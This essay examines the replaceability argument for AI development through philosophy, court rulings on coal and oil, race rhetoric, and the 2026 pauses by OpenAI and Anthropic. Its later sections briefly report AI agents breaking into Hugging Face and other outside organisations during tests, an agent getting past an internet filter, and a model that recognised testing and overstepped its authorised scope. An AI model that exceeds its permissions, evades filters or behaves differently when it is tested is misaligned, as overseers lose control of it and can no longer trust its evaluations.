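A developer that can't measure its effect on rivals may fall back on the simpler defence that someone else will build the system anyway. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Weapons scientists and coal companies used it long before AI developers did, so philosophers and courts have already considered it.

The argument combines a prediction and a moral rule. The prediction, the replacement claim, is that if I refuse to do something harmful, someone else will do it and cause the same harm. The moral rule, the no-difference principle, is that I may do something harmful if the harm would happen whether or not I did it. If both are true, I may go ahead.

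This works only if the replacement is complete. Suppose I would cause harm h. If I refuse, someone takes my place with probability r and causes harm g. The difference I make is then

h − rg.

If a project would kill 1,000 people whoever ran it, and there is a 90% chance that someone would replace me, my taking part adds 100 expected deaths. That is a large harm, even though I would very likely be replaced. If my replacement would be more careless and kill 1,200 people, my taking part saves 80 lives on average. The case for a careful developer to keep building depends on the replacement being more careless in this way.

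### A job in a weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of this argument in 1973. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers him work in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects because he opposes chemical warfare, and the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins. In Williams's original, the job would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

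Williams accepts the replacement claim but argues against the no-difference principle. He thinks people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from their responsibility for what they fail to stop others doing. In his view, George cannot keep his integrity under a theory that tells him to abandon a deep conviction whenever someone else's plans make that efficient.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, could try to excuse George from the job by counting remote effects such as his distress or the example he sets. Williams finds this unconvincing because, if taking the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard George's distress as a mistake. The more direct answer is that other people may die if George keeps his integrity. Anyone later killed by a weapon that the zealous chemist perfected would have had good reason to want George in the job.

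William MacAskill (2014) defends this way of thinking more fully in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of only one life a week if the next candidate would have saved nine. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose an engineer takes a job at a petrochemical company, causes no more pollution than the next applicant would have, and gives much of her salary to good causes. The people her work supposedly harms may be better off than if she had refused the job.

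MacAskill does not extend this reasoning to hit men or concentration camp guards, although someone else might be willing to do those jobs too. Some of his reasons are practical, for example that a morally sensitive person could hardly do such work and that it would discredit philanthropy. But he also says there are strong objections that don't depend on consequences, so even a defender of replaceability reasoning limits the no-difference principle.

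Replacement is also rarely a single step. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the person who fills a job leaves another one open, which somebody else fills, and so on. The effect of one refusal is the sum of the effects along the whole chain. If an AI company gave up a large training run, a rival or a weather service might rent the chips instead.

George's laboratory and MacAskill's petrochemical company each have one vacancy, so whoever takes the job keeps someone else out. An AI developer that builds a powerful system usually doesn't stop its rivals from building their own. The replaceability argument therefore fits AI best if the first such system determines the outcome for everyone. If several systems can each cause a catastrophe, a developer that joins in mostly adds to the harm its rivals do instead of replacing it.

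### Glover on side effects and stolen beans

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) considers a scientist much like George. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but joins in because someone else would if he didn't. Glover thinks this argument is very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He therefore mostly attacks the replacement claim, by looking for consequences the scientist has left out.

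People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help. If the question takes into account that others will act anyway, it usually gives the same answer the scientist reached. If it ignores that fact, acting on the answer can be disastrous. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone because it would be good if every country disarmed, and its enemies might then destroy it.

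Glover thinks side effects offer a more promising reason to refuse the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the other applicants might not choose to do. If he accepts, he makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he will look like a hypocrite if he later campaigns against it. Refusing on principle can improve the moral climate of science a little, whereas an applicant who fails to get the job will only complain about the lack of posts.

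Glover concedes that, despite the side effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. He contrasts such people with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose choices others would notice. A leading AI company is much closer to Russell's position, since governments, investors and rivals watch what it does.

Glover also answers people who say their share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go without lunch. Glover concludes that if the acts of a hundred people together do a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

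This principle suits AI harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, but it applies only to harms that come in degrees. It also doesn't rebut a bandit's excuse that another bandit would have taken the beans if he hadn't.

### Parfit and complicity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses harms that no one person could have prevented. In one case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off, given what the other does, so the no-difference principle would excuse them both. Parfit answers that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. He counts only the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

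Developers whose systems share one fatal flaw are like the two gunmen. Each adds no risk if the others deploy, but together they create all of it. A defender of building anyway can accept that the developers share the blame and still ask what a single developer should do. If the other four are certain to deploy, the fifth saves nobody by refusing. Parfit's principle also fits George's case badly, because if George takes the job, the other chemist never does the work. There is then only one act, not a set of acts that together cause harm.

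Work on complicity partly fills this gap by basing responsibility on participation. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part, whatever difference their own part makes. He discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945, each of whom could truthfully say the city would have burned without him. On this view, George is accountable for the laboratory's weapons even if he slows the work.

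A defender can reply that competing AI companies have no common project, since each would rather the others failed. That seems right, so Kutz's argument applies more clearly to an engineer inside one company than to the company itself. His argument also doesn't settle whether someone might reasonably accept a share of the blame to reduce the harm.

### What courts have said about coal and oil

Fossil-fuel companies have made the same argument in court. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal, which is used to make steel, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales. The company said that if Australia refused, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. It added that emissions might even rise, because Australian mines meet some of the world's highest environmental standards. This argument closely resembles the claim that a careful AI developer should keep building because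 its rivals are worse.

The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission and rejected both claims. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no certainty that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill. India had begun to tax coal, other countries were tightening their rules, and some might follow Australia's example if it refused the mine. The company had also produced no evidence on prices, which would affect how much coal other mines supplied.

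Preston also thought the argument was illogical. If a mine's environmental impact is unacceptable, he wrote, it does not become acceptable because a "hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might have the same impact. Here he was rejecting the no-difference principle, and his objection would apply even if the company had proved that another mine would open.

Preston found that existing and approved Australian mines could supply the coking coal that steelmakers needed. That weakens the claim that production would move to dirtier mines abroad, but it makes some replacement within Australia more likely, which helps the company's case more than he acknowledged. The climate reasoning was not decisive, because Preston would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone.

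He relied partly on a 2017 American appeals court case about coal leases on federal land. The US Bureau of Land Management had assumed that other suppliers would replace all the coal if it refused the leases. The judges found no evidence for this assumption and called it irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. When a supplier withdraws, prices tend to rise, and some customers buy less or switch to another fuel.

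In its 2024 *Finch* judgment on oil wells in Surrey, the UK Supreme Court cited a UN Environment Programme estimate that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces long-run world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. On that estimate, other producers replace 40% to 80% of the undeveloped oil. Later that year, the High Court in London quashed permission for a coking coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria. It held that the government had made a legal error in accepting that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions.

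Some courts have accepted the argument. A commentary published by Mondaq criticises Preston for ignoring earlier Australian cases in which this happened. In one of them, Queensland's Land Court found that refusing the Alpha mine would not reduce global emissions, because power stations would burn coal from elsewhere. The state's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2016. The Land Court reached the opposite conclusion about another mine in 2022, after hearing different evidence.

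The Hague Court of Appeal has also both rejected and accepted this kind of argument. In 2018 it found that the Dutch government had not shown that stricter climate targets would drive companies abroad. In 2024 it overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, partly because Shell could have complied by no longer reselling other companies' fuel. Other traders would have taken over those sales, and the same fuel would have been burned.

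Shell's argument was strong because another company could easily take over the reselling. The Rocky Hill company's was weaker because a new mine needs investors, permits and years of construction. Training a frontier AI model is more like opening a mine, since few companies have the chips, staff and money to do it. But if one of them quit, rivals could hire its researchers and rent its chips, and several rivals are already close behind. Nobody has produced an estimate for AI comparable to the 0.2 to 0.6 barrels for oil.

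### Race rhetoric

The claim that someone else will build it anyway can become true because people repeat it. A company that says it is in a race gives its rivals a reason to start racing too. Glover describes "spirals", in which one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same, as when a few people sell a currency and their sales persuade others to sell.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Talk alone might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict between countries more likely, even if nobody was racing when it started. They also discuss how AI researchers should respond to such talk.

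AI companies have often used this argument when they wanted something from the US government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

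Politicians often talk this way too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed, and much of it suggests that it is not. China's main national AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

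Chinese competition is still real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of building AGI. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts important parts of the race narrative but accepts that the rivalry and its risks are real. An article from the Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as persistent pursuers who could probably follow closely if American companies reached superintelligence.

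If a company stops, a close follower can replace it, whether or not the follower thinks of itself as racing. But a follower that relies on the leader's methods would probably slow down if the leader did. "China will build it anyway" is therefore a weaker claim if China is following than if it would move just as fast on its own.

American companies are much better evidence for the replacement claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that the existing race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. Each of them therefore has good reason to expect that others would carry on if it stopped. Which rival a company names also matters, because American law could restrain all the American companies at once, whereas naming China makes domestic regulation look futile.

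### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he believed the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had seen from the beginning that this hardly justified his being there. He stayed because he could not be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, and he resigned.

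In *Retrospective*, John Holdren writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared Germany would build one first. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that some stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. They tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

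The hope of ending the war with Japan sooner was a serious reason, and people can change their reasons without being dishonest. But many of the scientists had joined for a different reason, and most had never separately decided to build a bomb for use against Japan. They also had little chance to discuss it. *Rotblat* (2009), a post about the history of the Pugwash peace conferences, reports that US officials accused Rotblat of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

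Fear of an aggressor may justify designing a weapon, but other people can use the design long after the aggressor has gone. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* makes this point about Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on an atomic bomb from 1935 to 1942. The same applies to an AI developer that publishes a training method to beat a particular rival.

### Five questions for a developer

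A developer that says others will build the system anyway may be giving a good reason or a convenient excuse. The cases above suggest five questions that help tell the two apart.

1. Did it fix its baseline beforehand? Rotblat's colleagues never agreed on what would count as the end of the German threat. A developer should say in advance which rivals it means and what lead over them would be enough for it to slow down.
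2. Has it counted its rivals' reactions? The Bureau of Land Management ignored the effect of lost coal on prices. A developer makes a similar mistake if it assumes that its rivals would work at the same speed without it.
3. Has an outsider checked the claim? At Rocky Hill, experts for both sides gave evidence and a judge with no stake in the mine decided.
4. Would it stop if its rivals did? If rivals are its only reason to continue, it would have no reason left.
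5. Has the reasoning ever led it to hold back? A developer can say it must build to keep its lead when it is ahead and to catch up when it is behind. If it always reaches the same conclusion, the reasoning isn't guiding its decisions.

A short calculation shows how informative the last question can be. Suppose a sincere developer would hold back in one of every five decisions, and a developer making excuses never would. If an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind, three decisions in a row to go ahead reduce the chance that it is sincere to about a third. After ten, the chance is about 10%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and a sincere developer might never have faced a case that called for restraint.

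These questions are about how a company uses the replacement claim and can't show whether the claim is true. A company may use the claim as an excuse even when it is true, or may sincerely believe it and be wrong about its rivals.

### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In its 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that the right policies would ensure that American-led AI "continues to prevail over CCP-built [Chinese Communist Party-built] autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal.

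OpenAI clearly named China as its rival but is not known to have said how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down, so its baseline is incomplete. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has estimated how China would react to faster American development. No outsider is known to have checked the submission's picture of China. The official who looked into Altman's 2017 claim was unconvinced, but that was a different claim made eight years earlier, so the official's doubts are only weak evidence against this one.

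There is too little evidence to judge whether OpenAI would stop if China did. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise applies only when a rival is ahead, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival held back.

The submission does badly on restraint. In it, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules, but never to argue against anything the company wanted. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. Competition evidently doesn't decide everything at OpenAI, though this doesn't show that the company would ever treat its rivals' behaviour as a reason to wait.

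### Anthropic's entente strategy

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic, and confront those that did not with a superior military.

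Amodei considered how rivals would react, which the coal companies did not, but his strategy relies heavily on the rivals eventually giving in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticises a similar plan by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for assuming that China would not start a preventive war. Amodei's baseline is as incomplete as OpenAI's, because he didn't say how large a lead would be enough. He credited the idea to a RAND draft, so the draft isn't an independent check on it.

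Anthropic does better on whether it would stop if its rivals did, since it promises in its current policy to adopt stricter safeguards if they are careful too. Stricter safeguards fall short of stopping, though, and nobody has yet had the chance to test the promise.

Reasoning about rivals also seems to have led Anthropic to wait in one case. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic thus waited until its model would no longer be ahead, as a sincere believer in the replacement claim should.

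That evidence comes from Anthropic itself and is several years old. The company has since moved to the frontier, where the same reasoning would more often favor waiting. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published an estimate of how much later its rivals would reach the same capabilities if it stopped.

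## What a developer achieves by stopping alone

A developer might achieve five things by stopping alone. It might delay its rivals. It would remove the risk from its own systems, and its sacrifice might persuade outsiders that the danger is real, which could lead rivals or governments to act. Even if none of this happened, the developer would have honoured a duty not to gamble with other people's lives. Each benefit depends on different conditions, and a pause can easily meet some of them but not others.

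### Its own risk and the pace of the frontier

Whether a pause removes the developer's own risk depends on what the developer stops. If it withholds a release, customers can't misuse the model, but someone can still steal it, and the model can still cause harm while the company tests or uses it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The public's gain also depends on the rivals. In the earlier example of five developers, each with an independent risk of 10%, total risk falls from 41% to 34% if one stops and the others carry on as before. If all the risk comes from a flaw they share, total risk doesn't fall.

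To slow the frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, a developer must be in front. Suppose it leads by L months and its rivals work at v times their usual speed while it is stopped. If the pause lasts long enough, they catch up after

L/v months,

and until then the frontier stands still. Dario Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With a three-month lead and rivals at their usual speed, even a year-long pause holds the frontier still for only three months. If the rivals had relied on the leader's methods and slowed to four-fifths of their usual speed, it would stand still for 3.75 months and then advance more slowly. A developer in second place delays nothing directly, though its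 absence may take some pressure off the leader.

AI that does research could shorten these delays. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a company that pauses for a month while a rival's AI systems do several months' worth of research. If the rival did three months' work in that month, it would close a three-month gap.

The developer also has to stop the work that drives progress. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports a model in which this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

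Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If it continued to do this, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. On his estimates, the waiting period has several times the effect of the pretraining delay, which got more press coverage.

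### Persuading outsiders, rivals and governments

A pause is convincing evidence of danger only if a developer that saw no danger would be unlikely to pause. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has found something alarming. If alarmed developers pause half the time and others only 5% of the time, a pause raises the observer's estimate to 81%. If pausing is also good publicity, so that 40% of unalarmed developers would do it, a pause raises the estimate to only 35%.

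Critics of Anthropic think its announcements are closer to the second case. Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, said the company's earlier talk of keeping the option to pause was "cost-free" and suited a coming share sale well. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining start date or will see the new one. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors still could not tell whether Anthropic had found a danger, and Amodei said no particular incident or concern prompted the decision.

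Rivals may copy a safety practice if it helps them recruit. Amodei says he asks new Anthropic hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic encourages rivals to race by racing itself, and that it could set the same safety example from second place.

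A competitor gives up much more by copying a pause than by copying most safety practices. In a January 2026 interview quoted in Liron Shapira's *Special Report*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country also paused. One company pausing alone falls far short of that condition.

Governments had more reason to react in 2026 than in any earlier year, but by the autumn the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You* still credits the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon, among other events, with alarming AI companies' staff and getting the attention of the public and Washington. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that AI could "kill us all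 by the end of the decade", as Business Today reported. His resignation is evidence that one person can draw attention to a danger by leaving, but it is little evidence of whether politicians would respond to a company that stopped.

### A duty not to impose the risk

According to the argument from duty, it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. A developer whose system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe exposes everybody to that risk, so by this argument it must stop, however its rivals react and even if they expose the same people to the same risk. HSE's upper limits rest on a similar premise, and Bernard Williams's argument about George's laboratory job supports a similar conclusion.

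This duty needs a limit, because drivers and reactor operators also impose small risks on strangers. A risk threshold can set that limit, provided it caps the risk the developer itself creates, which doesn't shrink when rivals become more reckless.

A defender of building can reply that the people at risk might want the developer to continue. In an earlier example, a careful developer lowered total risk from 19% to 15% by joining an existing race. Anyone who believed those numbers might consent to its taking part, and a developer that stopped anyway would be protecting its conscience while leaving them at greater risk.

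But no developer has asked for that consent, and a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of what the public would accept. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so a developer has little reason to assume they would agree. The duty to stop seems strongest when the risk a developer itself creates is high and its claim to be reducing everyone's risk rests on guesses about its rivals. If the developer had good evidence that continuing would greatly reduce everyone's risk, it would be much harder to insist that it stop.

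Even Anthropic accepts that it would have to stop if the danger were high enough. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he gave no probability at which that would happen.

### The dispute over *Against SURA*

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the case for stopping alone in an essay called *Against SURA*, his own abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander defines SURA as the view that companies that take AI alignment seriously must stop even if the race will continue without them, and that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. Under the same definition, countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others. Alexander adds that people who hold this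 view have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

Alexander does want a pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps explaining that he wants a mutual, enforceable agreement with China, while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either.

The essay sorts strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the best version of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In this version, the companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead for now. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before their less careful rivals catch up.

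According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A is better but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C. If the careful companies and employees have already stopped, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C. Alexander also thinks that demands to stop unilaterally make Plan A less likely.

Mowshowitz calls the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that if everyone followed SURA completely, Plan C would suffer, but thinks a little more pressure to stop could help both plans. For example, an employee who quits and raises the alarm may make the remaining staff more worried about safety. He also rejects Alexander's claim that AI safety circles had reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and says the full version is rare.

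### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier developer stop all its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capability research too. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products. If other developers didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

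This avoids much of what Alexander objects to. The company keeps its staff and its income from existing models, and it can still carry out a fallback plan later. But a pause in 2026 uses up part of its lead, which it then can't use for a pause when AI is more dangerous. Rodriguez's example instead supports pausing earlier, since a month's pause will set a company back further once AI does most of the research.

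Irving also disputes the claim that a conditional pause must be easier to obtain than an unconditional one. The reasoning behind the claim is that a company willing to stop whatever its rivals do should also be willing to stop if they stop. But a company that pauses by itself can define the pause to suit its own teams and announce it the same day, whereas under a conditional promise it first has to decide whether its rivals have done enough. If a rival says it has halted frontier training but keeps refining an existing model, one executive may think this satisfies the condition and another may think it a trick. The company then has to act on that judgement at great expense. Irving thinks companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so they may find a conditional promise harder to carry out than to sign.

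Lifland recommends something similar for a whole country. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but no faster than necessary to stay ahead.

Mowshowitz says several times that he and Alexander should "talk price", and a simple calculation shows which probabilities matter. Suppose that without a joint pause, total risk is 25% if a careful developer stays in the race, which is also Alexander's overall estimate of the chance of doom, and 30% if it leaves for good. Suppose also that a joint pause would cut the risk to 5% and has a 10% chance of happening if the developer keeps going. Expected risk if it keeps going is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25%, or 23%. Stopping would reduce expected risk only if it raised the chance of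 a joint pause from 10% to more than 28%.

That is a lot to ask of one company. But if a temporary pause raises the risk from a continuing race only from 25% to 26%, the chance of a joint pause needs to rise only to a little over 14%. And if the developer's presence makes its rivals more dangerous, stopping may lower the risk even if nobody follows. The 5%, 10%, 26% and 30% figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

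### Where they disagree on facts and where on ethics

Much of the dispute is over how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander has said that a really good version has a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka answered that he found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is uncertain, but he can see several ways the probability of doom could exceed 90%, including poor execution by the companies and bad decisions after they have solved alignment. Giving up a careful company's lead therefore looks like a much greater loss to someone who agrees with Alexander than to someone who agrees with Habryka.

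They also disagree about how rivals, politicians and the remaining employees would react to a company that stopped. Better evidence could in principle settle the disagreement, but it might come too late to be useful.

The ethical disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on every probability. Mowshowitz says he doesn't believe in absolute moral duties, but that building something that might kill everyone looks like a clear violation of one. He accepts that somebody might do it anyway after weighing the consequences, but objects to pretending it is innocent. Buterin asks what would happen if everybody reasoned like Alexander. Each side in a race believes it is the responsible one, so each could adopt Plan C and accelerate. He concludes that in practice Plan C is almost the same as openly trying to dominate the technology.

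In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says he would first try for a general pause, then for one among the careful companies. If both fail, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped one group should reward the other. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the safety company's people are more upstanding.

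These analogies differ mainly in how dangerous the better side is. Ukraine can win its war without putting the whole world at risk, whereas a careful developer might cause the catastrophe by winning. The nuclear comparison is closer because nuclear weapons endanger everyone, but a country keeps them partly to deter an attack, and building a second AI system doesn't obviously deter a rival from deploying its own. Alexander's comparisons are reasonable if the careful developer's risk is 1% and its rival's is 50%, but Pace's fit better if the figures are 20% and 25%.

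### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

There is some evidence about how companies behave when they stop. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, the longest delay by either company that year. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public learned of this loss months later.

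OpenAI first paused training in August, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A written capability threshold also played a part, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

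OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez calls this expensive and admirable, but says that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. She says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause therefore didn't establish whether the model's risk was below an acceptable threshold.

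Anthropic restricted some of its work that summer after its models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic did not stop training altogether, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

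OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both accounts tie the pause to an incident rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

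Days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Of the cases, this is the closest to the ordinary use of a threshold, since a company tested a model, found the result unacceptable and didn't release it. But the model failed OpenAI's own standard, which OpenAI had not published as a probability of harm.

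Anthropic delayed its pretraining from November to January, though no incident had prompted it. It wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (the files a thief would need), and it may extend the delay in January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

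Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day the six-week delay was announced. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but the rise still suggests that investors were not very worried about the delay.

### What rivals did next

Rivals mostly carried on after OpenAI paused in September. Within weeks, Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models, with four released between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That autumn METR, which Anthropic had invited to inspect its data and interview its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz describes many people expecting advanced AI sooner in response.

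OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August, but each had just had an incident of its own, so this is poor evidence that either was following the other. None of the six cases clearly shows one company stopping because another had.

Six cases are too few to rule out such an effect. If each pause independently had a 20% chance of leading a rival to stop, there would still be about a 26% chance that none of the six would do so (0.8^6). The cases are also not independent, because they involve only two companies and several followed the same summer's incidents. In most of them, OpenAI or Anthropic paused to fix a particular problem, not to persuade anyone. No company has tried what Irving wants, which is to stop openly, invite others to join and say when it will resume if they don't.

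The cases show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks, or withhold a model for months, and remain a leader. They give much less reason to expect a company to stop for a year, or to stop because its estimate of catastrophic risk had passed a threshold set in advance.

### Compton's limit

The best-known example of such a number comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have abandoned the bomb if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the result was slightly lower and the work continued.

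A threshold of three in a million is very strict by the standards of AI risk estimates. It is more than 16,000 times lower than the 5% that the median researcher gave in the survey by Grace and colleagues. But with about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that threshold still amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths.

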